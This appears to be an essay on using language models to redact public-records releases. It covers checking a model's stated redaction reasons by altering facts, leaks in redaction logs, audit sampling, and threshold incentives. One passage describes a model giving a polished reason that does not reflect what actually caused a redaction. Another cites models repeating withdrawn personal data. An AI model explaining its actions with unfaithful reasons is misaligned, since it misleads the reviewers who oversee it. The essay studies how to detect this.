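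The main textual argument against this is that Congress demanded "specific reasons" in at least seven other provisions but not here. Foster replies that a reason can be sufficient without being highly specific, and that Congress would hardly have required reasons in more than 300 provisions if empty ones were enough. This reading is plausible, but Foster expects courts not to enforce it and so wants Congress to act.

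Foster also suggests that AI might one day explain redactions "with mathematical precision". A language model can write a fluent explanation for every redaction, but the explanation may not describe what caused the model to redact the text. For example, the model could describe a sentence as "predecisional and deliberative" when it had redacted the sentence mainly because it contained the words "I think".

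An office can test whether the model's stated reason for a redaction is the real one by changing the fact it relies on. If the model says it withheld 555-0142 because the number isn't listed, the office can give it a directory that lists the number. If the model still redacts the number and gives a new reason, the first reason probably wasn't the real one. For the opinion about landlords, the office can remove "I think" and keep the meaning the same.

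A reason that fails this test may still be legally correct, and a reviewer can check it against the exemption and the facts. But the office shouldn't use it to diagnose the model. A polished explanation could also make a weak redaction harder to challenge, which would be worse than obvious boilerplate.

### When explanations reveal secrets or take too long

A detailed redaction log can repeat the text that was withheld. *Nothing to See Here* (2026) studied the traces that language models leave in finished work after a user withdraws an item. Among the traces that identified the item, 92% of those involving personal information repeated it word for word. A model asked to explain a redaction could easily write "withheld Maria's mobile number, 555-0142".

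The office can keep the full log private and publish a shorter one that lists the exemption, a general description and the length of the gap where that is safe. The public version needs the same checks for leaks as any other release. Even a general description would reveal some secrets. In the Shapiro case, the FBI said it couldn't name a particular investigative technique "even generically" without revealing exempt information. In such cases, an auditor with security clearance or a judge has to read the private log.

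The other objection is that explanations take time that an overworked office could spend on pending requests. Foster answers that inconvenience doesn't cancel a legal duty, and that an official who has thought through a redaction needs little extra time to write down the reason.

The second answer is weaker when software proposes the redactions. The health department's test system made 148,813 redactions in one run, and explaining them at one minute each would take about 2,480 hours. The office can reduce this time by writing one explanation for each group of nearly identical redactions, such as confirmed Social Security numbers, and writing individual explanations only for opinions and doubtful identifiers. The software can fill in most of the other log entries automatically.

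### When an audit should change the threshold

No single overrule rate shows that a threshold is wrong. In the earlier example, the threshold for an official's opinion was 67%, so about a third of the opinions that score just above it should turn out to be harmless. If the auditor checks 100 of these and overrules 33, the threshold is working as intended, although the office still has to release those 33 passages. Chance could raise the count to about 42. If the auditor overrules 43 or more, the office should first check whether the model's probabilities are still accurate and correct them if necessary. It should change the threshold only if the harm of wrongly withholding an opinion has changed relative to the harm of wrongly releasing one.

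The office also needs a limit on unjustified redactions in the final release, after people have reviewed the model's suggestions. A limit of 25%, the figure that troubled the court, would allow one redaction in four to be unjustified, which is far too many. An office could aim for 5% and review a whole category again whenever an audit shows that the true rate is probably higher. In a sample of 400, about 30 unjustified redactions would show this. To apply the limit to each exemption, the auditor needs a large enough sample for each one, as the Shapiro court pointed out.

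An agency has a strong incentive to fix only the leaks. Kevin Bell argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *FOIA Deserves Sincerity, Not More Bullshit* that even conscientious officials are committed to their agency's mission, and that its lawyers are trained to protect its interests. After an embarrassing leak, the easiest response is to lower the threshold. The table shows what would happen to the housing office's 10,000 spans if the office had no reviewers and lowered its threshold from 2% to 1%, with a leak still weighted at 50 and an over-redaction at 1.

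| | 2% threshold | 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 20 | 8 |
| Over-redactions | 820 | 1,808 |
| Total cost | 1,820 | 2,208 |

A leak audit alone would make a threshold change that causes over-redaction look like a great success. The agency should therefore have to test every proposed threshold for both leaks and over-redaction on the same documents, decide beforehand how serious each kind of error is, and publish the two results together. Auditors should report to someone outside the office that handles requests, and the log should record who changed the threshold and why.

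The agency should also apply the audit's findings to other records. ISOO's (2026) notice on declassification appeals requires agencies to update their classification guides after the appeals panel overrules them. A redaction office could similarly search its log for redactions like those the auditor overruled and review them.

If the housing office still wanted the 1% threshold, it would have to justify hiding 988 more harmless passages to prevent 12 leaks. That makes sense only if a leak is more than 82 times as harmful as an over-redaction, and the office had previously set that ratio at 50.
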